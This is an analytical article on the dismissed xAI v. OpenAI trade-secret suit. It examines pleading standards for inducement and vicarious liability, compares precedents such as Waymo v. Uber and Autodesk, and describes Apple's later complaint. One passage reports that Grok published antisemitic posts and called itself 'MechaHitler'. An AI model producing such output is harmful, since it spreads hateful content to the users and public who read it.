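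OpenAI stated in its answer that xAI had its staff use personal messaging apps on personal devices for work. It also stated that, in some cases, xAI kept sending information to people who had left the company and were trying to leave the message channels. That would explain why former employees still had old work chats on their phones, but not why they shared them. It could also hurt xAI's argument that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets.

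The employee who tried to open xAI's internal information had already started at OpenAI. Courthouse News Service describes the target as a document about data centre optimisation, and Engadget also mentions hiring information. This is the only specific act in xAI's account that clearly happened while the person worked for OpenAI, and by xAI's own allegations the employee failed to get the information.

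xAI alleged no specific action by the remaining two. On OpenAI's reading, the original complaint had been thinner still. In its October motion OpenAI counted five named people about whom xAI alleged nothing beyond taking a job at OpenAI, and asked the court to strike those passages if it did not dismiss the whole case. By the time of Lin's notice there were specific allegations about three of the five, namely the two with the chats and the one who failed to get in.

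### OpenAI's account

OpenAI denied that it had lured people away from xAI to get secrets and that it had obtained any. It said in its answer that xAI's employees were "fleeing", and not only to OpenAI. It pointed to the departures of the general counsel, the founding engineer, another senior xAI lawyer and the chief executive of X, the social media company that xAI owns. None of them joined OpenAI. It also noted that many of the departures came in the same summer as a series of incidents in which Grok published antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler".

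OpenAI said it hired from xAI because experience in AI is a common-sense thing to look for in a recruit, and that xAI recruited the same way. Several of xAI's founders had come from competitors, including Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI added that it tells employees it does not want other companies' confidential information. New hires must agree not to bring any with them or use it in their work.

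OpenAI said that it did not ask Li to download the code he allegedly stole, that he did not transfer it to OpenAI, and that he did not tell OpenAI he had it. It also said no facts suggested that it had encouraged Fraiture's alleged theft or that he had transferred anything. Before the suit, OpenAI's lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI which information was supposed to be missing, so that OpenAI could check whether it had any of it and deal with the problem if it did. According to OpenAI, xAI sued without replying.

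OpenAI made these statements in its own defence before xAI amended its complaint, and xAI has not had the chance to test them through discovery.

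## Why did the recruiting contacts not show that OpenAI induced the copying?

Even if Li and Fraiture copied xAI's source code as xAI described, xAI still had to connect OpenAI to the copying. The most direct way would have been to allege that OpenAI had received, shared or used the code. In her tentative notice, Judge Lin found no facts to support any of these claims. Tishler observed that xAI also did not allege that OpenAI had built the material into its systems.

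That left inducement, which did not depend on the code reaching OpenAI, as Lin approached it. xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging the copying, but Lin found "no nonconclusory allegations that permit a reasonable inference of inducement" in her February order, which the Daily Journal quotes. She wrote of the two engineers' copying that "there is no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so". She repeated the words "told or encouraged" in June, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*.

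"Encouraged" covers more than ordering a theft. A recruiter could encourage one by hinting that code would be welcome or by promising a bonus for it. But xAI still had to allege some fact about what a person at OpenAI had said or done.

xAI's restraining order against Li did not show that OpenAI induced the copying either. xAI attached the order to its first amended complaint, and Beck Reed Riden thought this strengthened the argument that "the same conduct, extended to OpenAI," violated the DTSA. But the court had granted the order on evidence of what Li did, and none of that evidence showed that anyone at OpenAI had asked him to do it.

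xAI had a few circumstantial facts about the recruiting, but most of them also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI offered some of these explanations in its court papers.

### Eight departures and one recruiter

xAI wanted the court to see the eight departures as an organised raid on its secrets. Lin accepted that people had left and drew nothing further from it. In a passage that Bloomberg Law quotes from the February order, she wrote that instead of misconduct by OpenAI, xAI had pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time".

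People often leave a company in clusters because they worry about the same problems at work and the first to go tell their friends about the new place. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, describing staff leaving xAI for several destinations.

xAI also relied on whom OpenAI had hired, namely people who knew its code or its data centres. The trouble is that the engineers who know a company's code best tend to be the ones who wrote it, so a competitor choosing purely on skill would end up with much the same list. An internal OpenAI document ranking candidates by the xAI secrets they could reach would have separated the two explanations. So would an offer to somebody who had access to the code but none of the skills OpenAI needed.

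The allegation of a shared recruiter covered only two of the eight, Li and Fraiture. xAI inferred that she had prompted both men to copy. But a company that hires two engineers from the same competitor in the same summer may well assign both to one recruiter. Had xAI alleged that she asked each of them for code, the shared recruiter would have mattered a great deal, because a misunderstanding with one candidate would have been a less likely explanation. xAI might have found such evidence among its own staff, since any engineer who had talked to this recruiter and turned her down could have said whether she had asked about code.

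### Signal messages and a cloud link

xAI treated the use of Signal as a sign of concealment. Encryption does hide messages, but a candidate who still works for a competitor has an obvious reason to keep a job search away from his employer, and a recruiter has the same reason to be discreet. By OpenAI's account, xAI's employees used personal messaging apps even for their ordinary work. OpenAI also reproduced emails in which the recruiter sent Li the link that she had mentioned on Signal. If those emails are genuine, she was not keeping that part of the exchange to the encrypted app.

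xAI had evidently learned what some of the Signal messages said, since it quoted one and described another. Neither was a request for files. There may have been other messages that were worse for OpenAI, but the choice of app tells a judge nothing about what they said. It would have been different if the recruiter had moved the conversation to Signal when the subject of xAI's code came up, or had told Li to delete what they had written about it.

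The cloud link raised a similar suspicion, that OpenAI had given Li somewhere to put the code. But the link could have been for recruiting paperwork, and xAI itself alleged that Li uploaded the code elsewhere. xAI would have had a much stronger argument if it had alleged that the link let Li upload files and that he had put at least one xAI file there.

### Copying during the offer talks

The timing looks worse for OpenAI. By xAI's account, Li uploaded the code the day after the recruiter messaged him about the link, and Fraiture copied it the day after he accepted his offer. xAI wanted the court to infer that something OpenAI told them had prompted the copying.

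An employee who plans to take files will usually do it shortly before leaving, when he is also talking to his next employer. The copying and the recruiting contacts would therefore fall close together whether or not the next employer knew about the files.

The dates have other possible explanations too. Li's alleged upload on 25 July came on the day he received the money from his second share sale, three days before he resigned. He may have been waiting for the money. This detail comes from xAI's separate case against Li, and Lin did not raise it in her notice. Fraiture already had his offer when he allegedly copied the code, so he did not need the code to get one, though he could have promised it earlier.

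xAI had originally suggested that generous pay was the bait. In its October motion, OpenAI called the recruiter's calls and the pay packages "unobjectionable conduct", and pointed out that xAI had itself offered Li and Fraiture "millions of dollars" in cash and shares to keep them. If xAI was willing to pay that much for their work, a large offer from OpenAI needs no sinister explanation.

Tishler pointed out that xAI did not allege that OpenAI had made either man's job conditional on disclosing secrets. Such a condition would have connected the pay to the theft. A message asking Li for a particular file, followed by his copying it, would have connected the timing to the theft.

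### The "nw!" message

Of these facts, an OpenAI recruiter's "nw!" message to Li came closest to being evidence of encouragement, because she sent it around the time of one of his alleged downloads. xAI's theory was that Li had told her what he was doing and she had approved.

In her tentative notice, Lin gave xAI the benefit of the doubt about the tone, but the complaint did not include what Li had said. He may have told the recruiter that he had the code, or he may have apologised for a late reply or asked to move a call. A judge who reads a complaint in the plaintiff's favour can choose the more damaging meaning of a quoted message, but she cannot supply an earlier message that the complaint leaves out.

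The order of events also matters, and the phrase "at around the time" leaves it unclear. If Li had already finished copying and had just confessed it to the recruiter when she wrote "nw!", that would be very bad for OpenAI. Its recruiter would have known about the theft and raised no objection, and her reply might have encouraged Li to bring the files with him. But it still would not show that she had prompted the copying. If Li had instead told her that he was about to download the code and she had answered "nw!", xAI would probably have had a plausible claim of inducement. The text of Li's message and the time he sent it were missing.

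### Li's interview presentation

xAI's allegation about the presentation raised a different problem, because here information had allegedly reached OpenAI. The claim therefore turned on what OpenAI knew about that information. As Lin recalled in her June order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she had found in February no alleged facts suggesting that OpenAI knew it was a trade secret, or that Li had acquired it improperly or was disclosing it improperly or by mistake.

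xAI might have made some headway on the duty of confidentiality. OpenAI knew where Li worked, and an AI company can guess that a competitor's engineers have signed confidentiality agreements. But such an agreement does not turn everything an engineer knows into a trade secret. In describing a past project, Li could have drawn on published methods and his own general skill as well as on real secrets, and an interviewer at another company could not necessarily tell which was which. A researcher who hears an unfamiliar technique may assume that it comes from a paper they have not read.

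OpenAI's knowledge would have been easy to infer if xAI had alleged that Li told a named interviewer he was about to reveal an xAI secret he was not allowed to share. xAI alleged nothing like that in February. Its March complaint described the presentation in far more detail and now also used it as evidence of inducement.

### The "whole gestalt" argument

At the hearing on 3 February, xAI's lawyers told Lin that the "whole gestalt" of the allegations against individual employees, or what they showed when taken together, was enough to state a claim against OpenAI (Atkins, 2026, *XAI Fights Uphill To Keep Alive OpenAI IP Theft Suit*).

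This is right as a general point about evidence. People who plan a theft seldom write the plan down, so a case against them may have to rest on many small facts. The law allows for that. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), a securities fraud case, the Supreme Court told judges to consider all the alleged facts together rather than test each one alone.

Weak facts add up when each is at least somewhat more likely if the accusation is true than if it is false. Courts do not calculate this, but a numerical example shows how it works. If five independent facts are each twice as likely if OpenAI encouraged the theft as if it did not, the five together are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times as likely, which is strong evidence. But if each fact is equally likely either way, each multiplies the odds by 1, and even fifty such facts would not change the odds that OpenAI encouraged the theft.

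If the recruiter used Signal with all her candidates, her use of it with both Li and Fraiture follows from their having the same recruiter. In that case, xAI counted one fact twice, and her messages to Fraiture add no evidence beyond her messages to Li.

Most of xAI's facts look close to neutral on this test. Some probably count slightly against OpenAI, since two engineers taking source code while dealing with the same recruiter is a little more suspicious than one doing so. But most of xAI's detail concerned whether the employees had taken things. More evidence of that strengthens the case against Li and Fraiture and does very little to show that anybody at OpenAI had encouraged them.

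xAI could have looked for a pattern that would have told the two explanations apart. Suppose xAI's own computer logs had shown that engineers who went to OpenAI tended to copy source code on the way out, and that engineers who went elsewhere did not. That difference would have called for an explanation, and encouragement by OpenAI would have been a plausible one. xAI would not have needed discovery to check, though eight people (only two of whom allegedly copied source code) is a small group from which to draw a pattern.

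In the February order, Lin considered the recruiting facts together. She listed the employees' taking of information, the similar timing, the shared recruiter and the encrypted app in a single sentence, and concluded that "without more" they did not support a plausible inference of encouragement. Her tentative notice had taken the employees largely one at a time, which may be what the lawyers were reacting to. Tishler also read the order as weighing the facts together, and Courthouse News Service reported that they failed "individually or collectively", though that phrase is the reporter's, not Lin's. But xAI has told the Ninth Circuit that Lin improperly discounted corroborating allegations, according to MLex.

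Lin set out a stricter version of the test in June, quoting *In re Century Aluminum* (2013). The Ninth Circuit held in that case that when only one of two competing explanations would make the defendant liable, facts that fit both are not enough. The plaintiff needs something more, such as "facts tending to exclude the possibility that the alternative explanation is true". The plaintiffs were shareholders who had to show that their shares came from a particular offering, but identical older shares were already trading, so shares bought after the offering could have come from either source. Lin used the passage to assess xAI's March complaint, so it doesn't state her February reasoning, but the recruiting contacts also fit both an explanation that would make OpenAI liable and one that would not.

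The Ninth Circuit also stated the test in terms more favorable to plaintiffs in *Starr v. Baca* (2011), holding that a complaint survives if both sides' explanations are plausible. A jail inmate had sued the Los Angeles County sheriff over an attack he blamed on deputies. The sheriff was not present, and the inmate did not allege that the sheriff had ordered anything. But the complaint listed years of reports and earlier incidents that had given the sheriff notice of violence in his jails, which together supported an inference that he knew about it and did nothing.

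*Starr* is probably the better precedent for a "gestalt" argument, but it also shows why xAI's version was weak. The inmate pleaded a series of facts that together bore on what the sheriff himself knew. xAI had no comparable series about what OpenAI knew of the copying. Its closest fact was the recruiter's "nw!", and xAI could not tell the court what she was answering.

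## Why was OpenAI not liable for what its new employees did?

An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's wrongdoing without knowing about it, so on this theory xAI did not need to show what OpenAI's recruiter had said or known. If a delivery driver runs a red light while making deliveries and causes a crash, his company pays for the damage, even if it told every driver to obey the traffic laws, because it profits from the driving. It does not pay for a crash he caused the week before he joined. Most of what xAI alleged likewise happened before the people concerned started at OpenAI.

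### The rule in *Flexport* and where it came from

Judge Lin took her rule from *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*, which she had decided in July 2025. In her tentative notice for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she explained that a company is not vicariously liable merely because a future employee stole secrets, even if he did so for the company's benefit. It can be liable only if it later used the secrets, or if the employee used them after he started work, within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

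Flexport, a logistics company, sued the start-up Freightmate AI and its two founders, former Flexport employees Bryan Lacaillade and Yingwei (Jason) Zhao. GeekWire reported that Flexport alleged the pair planned the company in secret while they still worked at Flexport. Lacaillade left, and Zhao allegedly "remained behind as a secret agent" to copy tens of thousands of sensitive documents, including source code. FreightWaves' *Flexport lawsuit accuses Freightmate AI of copyright infringement* quoted the defendants' position that the files "were inadvertently retained and not accessed or used by Freightmate". Freightmate also argued that its founders did none of the work on its product while Flexport employed them, according to Revill, in *Freightmate AI seeks dismissal of Flexport copyright lawsuit*.

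Lin let Flexport's claim of vicarious liability against Freightmate go ahead. OpenAI explained why in its October motion, which contrasted that case with its own. Flexport had alleged that its former employee kept the secrets, and that the defendants still had them and were using them to launch competing products and build partnerships at "incredible" speed. Freightmate had also released a product whose functions resembled those of the allegedly stolen code. The lawsuit continued into discovery, and The Loadstar later reported that the two companies were still arguing over access to documents.

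Flexport satisfied the rule that xAI failed to satisfy, probably in part because its opponent was a young company run by the two men it accused. If a founder has the files and his start-up quickly releases a similar product, one can easily suspect that the start-up used the files to build it. A similar product is much weaker evidence when one engineer joins a company the size of OpenAI, because hundreds of other people could have built it.

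The wording of the rule goes back past *Flexport* to *Alert Enterprise v. Rana*, which Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley decided in the same court in March 2023. Her opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re* (2023), describes the conduct of Imran Rana, head of global sales at the security company Alert Enterprise. Rana allegedly met the chief executive of a competitor, SoloInsight, several times before he resigned. Over four days around his resignation, he downloaded more than 2,600 files, and he copied others to a USB drive. He then ran two programs designed to destroy the evidence and joined SoloInsight as chief revenue officer.

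SoloInsight did not dispute that Alert had a plausible claim against Rana, and Corley accepted that Rana had plausibly taken the files to benefit SoloInsight. She still dismissed the claims against SoloInsight, because Alert had alleged no use of the files after Rana changed jobs, and he had taken them before SoloInsight employed him, so he could not have been acting within the scope of his employment there. Alert also called Rana SoloInsight's agent, which would have avoided this problem, but it alleged no facts to show that he was one.

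Alert had relied on *Cisco Systems v. Chung* (2020), in which a Cisco employee allegedly gave trade secrets to an executive at a competitor, Plantronics, who in return coached him and supported his application for a job there. The court let Cisco's vicarious liability claim against Plantronics proceed. But Plantronics was answerable for its own executive, who already worked there when he received the secrets, and not for the applicant who brought them. By the same reasoning, OpenAI might have been vicariously liable for an interviewer who knowingly took xAI's secrets from Li's alleged presentation. xAI alleged no facts about what any interviewer knew, so this theory failed for the same reason as its direct liability claim.

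### Has the Ninth Circuit decided the point?

The Ninth Circuit appears not to have decided whether a company is vicariously liable for a theft that a recruit committed before joining. Neither Lin's notice nor Corley's opinion cites a Ninth Circuit decision on the question. Both judges relied on other district court decisions, which do not bind the Ninth Circuit or other district judges.

Corley was also cautious in her wording. She wrote that Alert had not cited any law suggesting that a future employer would be liable without later use of the secrets. Lin's notice quoted the same words from *Flexport* as a general rule that such an employer is "[not] liable", with the "not" in square brackets.

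The rule is still hard to fault logically. Vicarious liability depends on employment, and the requirement that an employee act at least partly for the employer's benefit has better authority, since the district courts trace it to the Supreme Court's decision in *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* (1998). If the Ninth Circuit disagrees with Lin, the disagreement is more likely to be about how much a plaintiff must allege before a judge can infer that a new employee used what he took.

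### Everyone except Fraiture

Lin considered each employee separately in her notice. Li's case was the simplest because he never worked at OpenAI, so he could not have used anything from xAI on the job there.

The senior finance executive did join OpenAI, and xAI originally pointed to the similarity between his old and new work. According to OpenAI's motion, xAI alleged that he held a "data center-focused position" and relied on a remark in which he supposedly called xAI's data centre operations its "secret sauce". OpenAI replied that he had been talking about the people on the data centre team. On either reading, he thought xAI was good at building data centres, which is not evidence that he took anything.

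His hostility when xAI asked him for a certification did not make up for what the complaint lacked. Lin observed that employees may have many reasons for being hostile to an employer they are leaving. An article by Beck Reed Riden on the amended complaint mentions a more serious allegation, that this employee took a confidential plan for expanding xAI's data centres to OpenAI. Lin's notice contains no such allegation. The article also says that Li used OpenAI's network, which the court papers contradict, so it is not a reliable guide to what xAI alleged.

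Lin found that xAI had not shown that the chats kept by some employees contained trade secrets rather than ordinary company business. xAI also offered no facts suggesting that these employees shared the information as part of their jobs at OpenAI or to help OpenAI, since they might have passed it to a friend or a journalist.

The employee who tried to open xAI's internal information about data centres was already working at OpenAI at the time. If he had succeeded, xAI could have argued that he was gathering information for his new employer. But he failed, and the DTSA's definition of misappropriation, which covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, does not include attempts. The attempt might suggest that he wanted xAI's information for his work, but it is weak evidence that a different employee used source code.

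For the remaining two, xAI alleged no specific action that Lin could assess.

### Jimmy Fraiture, the hardest case

Fraiture is the only one of the eight who allegedly copied source code and then went to work for OpenAI. According to xAI's original complaint, as cited in OpenAI's motion, he copied the code on 31 July 2025 and started his new job on 2 September. xAI wanted Lin to infer that he had used the code at OpenAI.

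The inference has some appeal because an engineer copied his employer's source code the day after accepting a job with a competitor. An obvious possibility is that he planned to use it in the new job, though he might only have wanted a record of his own work or a reference to consult some day.

To use the copied code at work, Fraiture would still have had to keep it until he started at OpenAI, open it or draw on it there, and put something from it into his work. xAI alleged no facts about any of these steps.

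Lin cited *Alert Enterprise* in support. The comparison is fair, and in some ways Alert's case was stronger than xAI's. Rana allegedly took customer information, which a chief revenue officer could start using on his first day, and he had not returned any of the files when Alert sued. xAI's original complaint alleged that Fraiture had deleted the code before he joined OpenAI. Corley could not infer use from Rana's conduct, so Lin had little reason to infer it from Fraiture's.

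xAI's other fact was that Fraiture's new role resembled his old one. In the February order, as Nathan and colleagues quote it, Lin wrote only that it was "presumably" similar, which suggests that the complaint did not describe the job in much detail. But more detail might not have helped. Most people who change jobs stay in the same line of work, particularly when they join a direct competitor. If a similar role were enough to turn possession into use, nearly every new employee who had kept a file would count as having used it.

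Lin gave a similar policy reason for rejecting xAI's view, which would "automatically" expose a company to liability for unused files that a new employee had taken, even if the company neither knew beforehand nor approved afterwards.

That argument is awkward because courts regularly hold employers vicariously liable for acts they neither knew about nor approved, so OpenAI's possible ignorance cannot explain why it was not liable. If Fraiture had put xAI's code into OpenAI's systems, OpenAI would have been liable even if his managers knew nothing about it. The better justification is that a company benefits when an employee uses stolen code in its work, which makes it fair to hold the company liable. It is hard to see why it should be liable for a copy that sits unused on the employee's own device, since it gains nothing from that.

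Lin's reference to later approval points to another theory, ratification. A company ratifies an act when it accepts something another person has already done on its behalf. Alert also argued ratification. It had written to SoloInsight twice about Rana, and SoloInsight phoned to say none of the files were on its systems, but would not confirm that it had investigated. Corley held that this was not ratification, because Rana had not been SoloInsight's agent when he took the files and no facts suggested that the company had received or benefited from them.

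She contrasted this with *Cisco*, where executives who heard confidential information from a job candidate allegedly asked him for more when they should have warned him to stop. xAI described nothing like that in its dealings with OpenAI over Fraiture. OpenAI said its lawyers had asked xAI what was missing and received no reply. If that is true, OpenAI was in a better position than SoloInsight.

### How the restraining order against Li affected the case

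xAI's quick success against Li made it harder to hold OpenAI responsible for him. Lin, who was also the judge in that case, signed a temporary restraining order on 2 September 2025, about three weeks before xAI sued OpenAI. Li put up little resistance to the order as such. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), his lawyer conceded early in the hearing that the judge would issue one, and concentrated on the risk that parts of it would force Li to incriminate himself.

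xAI drafted the order and Lin modified it. The final text, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), kept Li out of generative AI work at every competitor of xAI, not only OpenAI, and forbade him even to discuss generative AI with their staff. It would expire on 7 October unless the court or the parties extended it.

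OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer, so he never had the chance to use xAI's code there. Sarah Tishler wrote in a commentary for Beck Reed Riden that the restraining order protected xAI's secrets but also prevented the events that could have made OpenAI vicariously liable. She advised other companies to consider this when they decide whom to sue first.

The order may not be why Li never worked at OpenAI, though. He was due to start on 19 August, two weeks before Lin signed it. In her earlier summary of OpenAI's answer, Tishler writes that Li accepted the offer by 1 August and that OpenAI revoked it "shortly thereafter", which could mean that OpenAI withdrew the offer before the order. In her later commentary, she puts the withdrawal after the order. If OpenAI dropped Li because of xAI's accusations, he would not have worked there even without a restraining order.

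xAI also probably didn't give up much. If Li had started at OpenAI, xAI would still have needed facts showing that he used the code, and it had no such facts about Fraiture, who did start there. Leaving Li free to take the job in the hope of a better lawsuit later would have risked the code that xAI wanted to protect. If xAI had knowingly taken that risk, it might also have struggled to show that it had made reasonable efforts to keep its secrets.

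### Why the unfair competition claim failed too

xAI's UCL claim had a separate defect, which would have been fatal even if xAI had described a clear theft by OpenAI. The UCL allows a company to sue over business practices that are "unlawful" or "unfair", and xAI relied on both words. A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it violates some other law, and the law that xAI chose was the DTSA. Between competitors, a practice is generally unfair if it threatens or harms competition.

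CUTSA was an obstacle to holding OpenAI liable for what its new employees did. Lin quoted *Mattson Technology v. Applied Materials*, a 2024 decision of the same court. According to *Mattson*, CUTSA "provides the exclusive civil remedy for conduct falling within its terms" and replaces other civil remedies based on misappropriation of a trade secret. Without this rule, a plaintiff who could not meet the requirements of trade secret law could make the same accusation under a different legal claim.

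CUTSA could displace xAI's other state claims even though xAI had not sued under it. OpenAI cited *Tri Tool v. Hales* (2023), in which a federal court in California held that the statute has this effect whether or not the plaintiff relies on it. A state statute cannot displace a federal claim, however, so Lin had to consider xAI's DTSA claim on its merits.

To test for displacement, courts remove the trade secret allegations from a claim and ask whether what remains would still be a valid claim. The "unlawful" part of xAI's claim failed this test because it consisted of an alleged violation of a trade secrets law.

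xAI had more to say about the "unfair" part. It argued that OpenAI had also harmed competition by poaching its employees, which a company can do without taking any secrets. Lin went back to the complaint and found that xAI had described the poaching only as a means of getting its secrets. The paragraphs explaining why OpenAI's conduct was unfair likewise relied on misappropriation alone. Once those allegations were gone, what remained was that OpenAI had hired eight people from a competitor, and California encourages that kind of competition. xAI had not alleged, for example, that OpenAI hired engineers it had no use for, simply to deprive xAI of them.

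In August 2025, a judge in the same district had similarly found an unfair competition claim preempted in a trade secret suit by the company Implicit Conversions (Bloomberg Law, *Case*, 2025). Part of that company's interference claim survived, but xAI had already dropped its own interference claim.

Losing the UCL claim probably did xAI little harm. Under the UCL, a private plaintiff can obtain only an injunction or the return of money or property, while the DTSA allows both injunctions and damages.

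## What facts would have been enough?

xAI did not have to succeed on every route to OpenAI's liability. One would have been enough, and on each of them a single fact about OpenAI would have been worth more than another ten about the employees. The table shows what Judge Lin found missing from the first amended complaint, and the kind of fact that would probably have filled the gap.

| Route | What xAI lacked | A fact that would probably have been enough |
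|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Anyone at OpenAI who received the source code, or who knew that Li's interview material was secret | A manager accepted a file from Fraiture, knowing that he had taken it from xAI |
| Inducement | Anything that a person at OpenAI said or did to prompt the copying | The recruiter asked for files, or made a job offer conditional on them |
| OpenAI's own disclosure or use | Any sign of xAI's secrets in OpenAI's systems, and anyone there who knew their origin | A team kept running a piece of code after its manager learned that it was xAI's |
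| Vicarious liability | Any use of the secrets by an employee after starting at OpenAI | Fraiture opened the copied code at work and put part of it into an OpenAI project |

xAI needed only to allege one of these facts, in enough detail for someone to check. An engineer's account of a phone call would have served, if xAI could give the date, the speaker and roughly what she said. The fact did not have to amount to a confession. If the recruiter had told Li that his offer would have to wait until OpenAI had seen how xAI trained Grok, Lin could have inferred the rest.

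The old employer can sometimes find evidence of requests and conditions in its own records, because departing employees leave messages behind. Evidence of use is harder to find, since the use happens at the competitor. By xAI's account, Fraiture started at OpenAI on 2 September 2025. xAI sued 22 days later, which left little time for signs of any use he had made of the code to appear.

### Signs of use that an outsider can see

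A plaintiff that cannot observe a competitor's internal operations can still use the competitor's products to support its claims. Beck Reed Riden collects several cases in which judges accepted such arguments.

In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), Autodesk, which makes the design program AutoCAD, sued a company whose competing program allegedly had the same oddities and bugs. Autodesk argued that only wholesale copying of its code could explain them, and the court refused to dismiss its trade secret claims. Programmers who solve the same problem separately may well build similar features, but they are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

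A defendant's sudden new ability can also suggest misconduct. In *Applied Biological Laboratories v. Diomics* (2021), the defendant had no experience in the industry before it allegedly obtained the plaintiff's secrets, and then it suddenly released a competing product. In *Yeiser v. Teknor Apex* (2017), the defendant had been unable to make a compact garden hose until it received the plaintiff's confidential designs. Both claims survived a motion to dismiss.

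In *3D Systems v. Wynne* (2022), the claim also got past the pleading stage, and the decision depended partly on patent filings. Patent applications can help a plaintiff because a company that wants a patent has to explain in public how its invention works. If the explanation resembles a competitor's secret, the competitor can attach the dated filing to its complaint. The filing may also be a wrong in itself, because it discloses the secret.

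All four of these rulings were about complaints, so none of the judges found that a defendant had actually used anything.

*WeRide v. Huang* (2019) was a ruling on evidence. WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued over AllRide, a competitor that its former chief executive and former head of hardware had allegedly founded with copied source code. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until trial, so it had to persuade Judge Edward Davila that it was likely to win. WeRide could not yet compare the two companies' code. Instead, its expert testified that nobody could have independently developed the advanced driving that AllRide showed in public ten weeks after one of the men left WeRide. Most competitors put their radar on the bumper or the mirror, but AllRide, like WeRide, had mounted it at the front centre of the roof. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful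 only with the radar there. Davila granted the injunction. He had also decided *Autodesk*, and he now has Apple's trade secrets case against OpenAI.

xAI failed an easier test than the one WeRide passed. xAI did not need an expert to show that OpenAI's progress was impossible without stolen code. It might have been enough to allege that an odd bug from the code Fraiture copied had appeared in an OpenAI product soon after he arrived, but xAI pointed to no such sign.

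### What an employer knows when it hires

The best-known case about an employer's knowledge is *Waymo v. Uber*. Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. He left in January 2016 and founded a self-driving truck company, Otto, which Uber bought later that year. Waymo grew suspicious when a supplier mistakenly copied it on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's.

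In May 2017 Judge William Alsup, of the same federal court that later heard xAI's case, granted Waymo part of the preliminary injunction it requested. He found strong evidence that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files before leaving. He also found that Uber had hired Levandowski when it knew or should have known that he had the files, and that some of the information had probably reached Uber's work on lidar, the laser sensors that detect a car's surroundings. He ordered Uber to take Levandowski off that work and return the files, but did not shut down the lidar programme. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial, so no jury decided the claims.

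Uber was an unusual employer because it was buying the engineer's company, Otto, as well as hiring him. Before the purchase, it hired a forensic firm to investigate Otto's founders and promised to indemnify them against some claims by their old employer. Few companies take such precautions unless they suspect that a new hire may have done something wrong.

xAI alleged nothing comparable about what OpenAI knew when Fraiture started. A warning letter could have changed that. If xAI had written to OpenAI in August 2025, listing the files Fraiture had copied, and OpenAI had set him to work on the same kind of code without asking him about them, xAI would have had the beginnings of a case like Waymo's. It would still have needed some sign that he used the files. OpenAI says it had asked xAI for that kind of detail.

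### Why AI training methods leave few outward signs

A competitor's expert can photograph the radar on the outside of a self-driving car. But a company's methods for training a language model are mostly in its internal code and its training pipeline, the steps and programs that prepare the data and produce the model. Customers see only what the finished model writes.

The arguments that worked in the earlier cases would have been weak against OpenAI for other reasons too. OpenAI had trained leading models for years before xAI existed, so nobody could present it as a newcomer with a sudden and unexplained ability. Fast progress would not have been strong evidence either, because AI companies release better models all the time. Beck Reed Riden points out that an outsider would find it difficult to tell whether progress came from stolen work or from a company's own research.

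Two chatbots can also share a quirk for innocent reasons. In December 2023, Grok refused a user's request, citing OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, then at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's writing and that xAI had accidentally included some in Grok's training data. A judge would therefore have good reason to give a resemblance between two chatbots less weight than the shared bugs in *Autodesk*.

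Beck Reed Riden says a deeper problem is that even the people who build these models cannot fully explain how they work. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in May 2024 that his company had "certainly" not solved interpretability, the problem of tracing a model's output to its causes. If the builders cannot do this, a plaintiff will struggle to show that a particular stolen file gave a model a particular ability.

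xAI probably does not have to show that its code made ChatGPT better, so this should not be a serious obstacle. In *PMC v. Kadisha* (2000), the California Court of Appeal treated employing a secret in research or development as use. If someone had pasted xAI's code into OpenAI's training software, comparing the files could reveal it without anyone having to understand the resulting model. The effect on the model might matter later, when a court calculated damages. The problem for a plaintiff drafting a complaint is that OpenAI has the files and logs.

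The plaintiff also has to say what its secret is. The law professor John Villasenor, cited by Beck Reed Riden, has found that a growing number of courts want the complaint to identify it with "sufficient particularity". A company that claims its whole training method as a secret will be claiming much that every competitor already knows.

Plaintiffs can still look for evidence in what AI companies publish, such as research papers, patent applications and open-source code. Beck Reed Riden advises them to have experts study a competitor's papers, patents and products before suing. If a paper from Fraiture's team had described a training technique that xAI had never published, including an arbitrary setting that two teams would be unlikely to choose independently, it would have been evidence fairly similar to Autodesk's bugs.

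### Apple's complaint against OpenAI

On 10 July 2026, less than a month after Lin dismissed xAI's case for good, Apple (2026) sued OpenAI in the same federal district in a dispute over hardware. OpenAI is developing consumer devices, and Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work there. Apple also sued two of them personally: Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer. The other defendant is io Products, a hardware company that Tan co-founded and OpenAI bought.

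Apple's lawyers seem to have written their complaint with Lin's June order in mind, according to Tishler's commentary in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Everything in Apple's complaint is still an allegation, as it was in xAI's.

**Requests at interviews.** Apple alleged that Tan told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their OpenAI interviews for "show and tell". A message to one of them suggested batteries and logic boards. OpenAI's instructions to candidates allegedly also asked for design files and prototypes, and one candidate was surprised that people could take these out of the office.

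xAI never found a request like this. How much it helps Apple depends on what the parts were. Anyone can buy an iPhone and take out the battery, and the DTSA permits that sort of study. A prototype of an unreleased product is another matter. So is the question that Tan allegedly put to candidates, using an internal Apple code name, about the plan for a product Apple had not announced. Apple also alleged that one candidate took screenshots of files on a confidential project in the hours before an interview, and that Tan then asked about the same project.

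Liu left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026. Apple alleged that he kept a work laptop and discovered, on about 9 February, that a software bug still let him into Apple's network storage. He allegedly told Alyssa Peng, a friend who still worked at Apple, that this was "so funny". Apple alleged that he then downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks, including a presentation on how the company makes and tests circuit boards.

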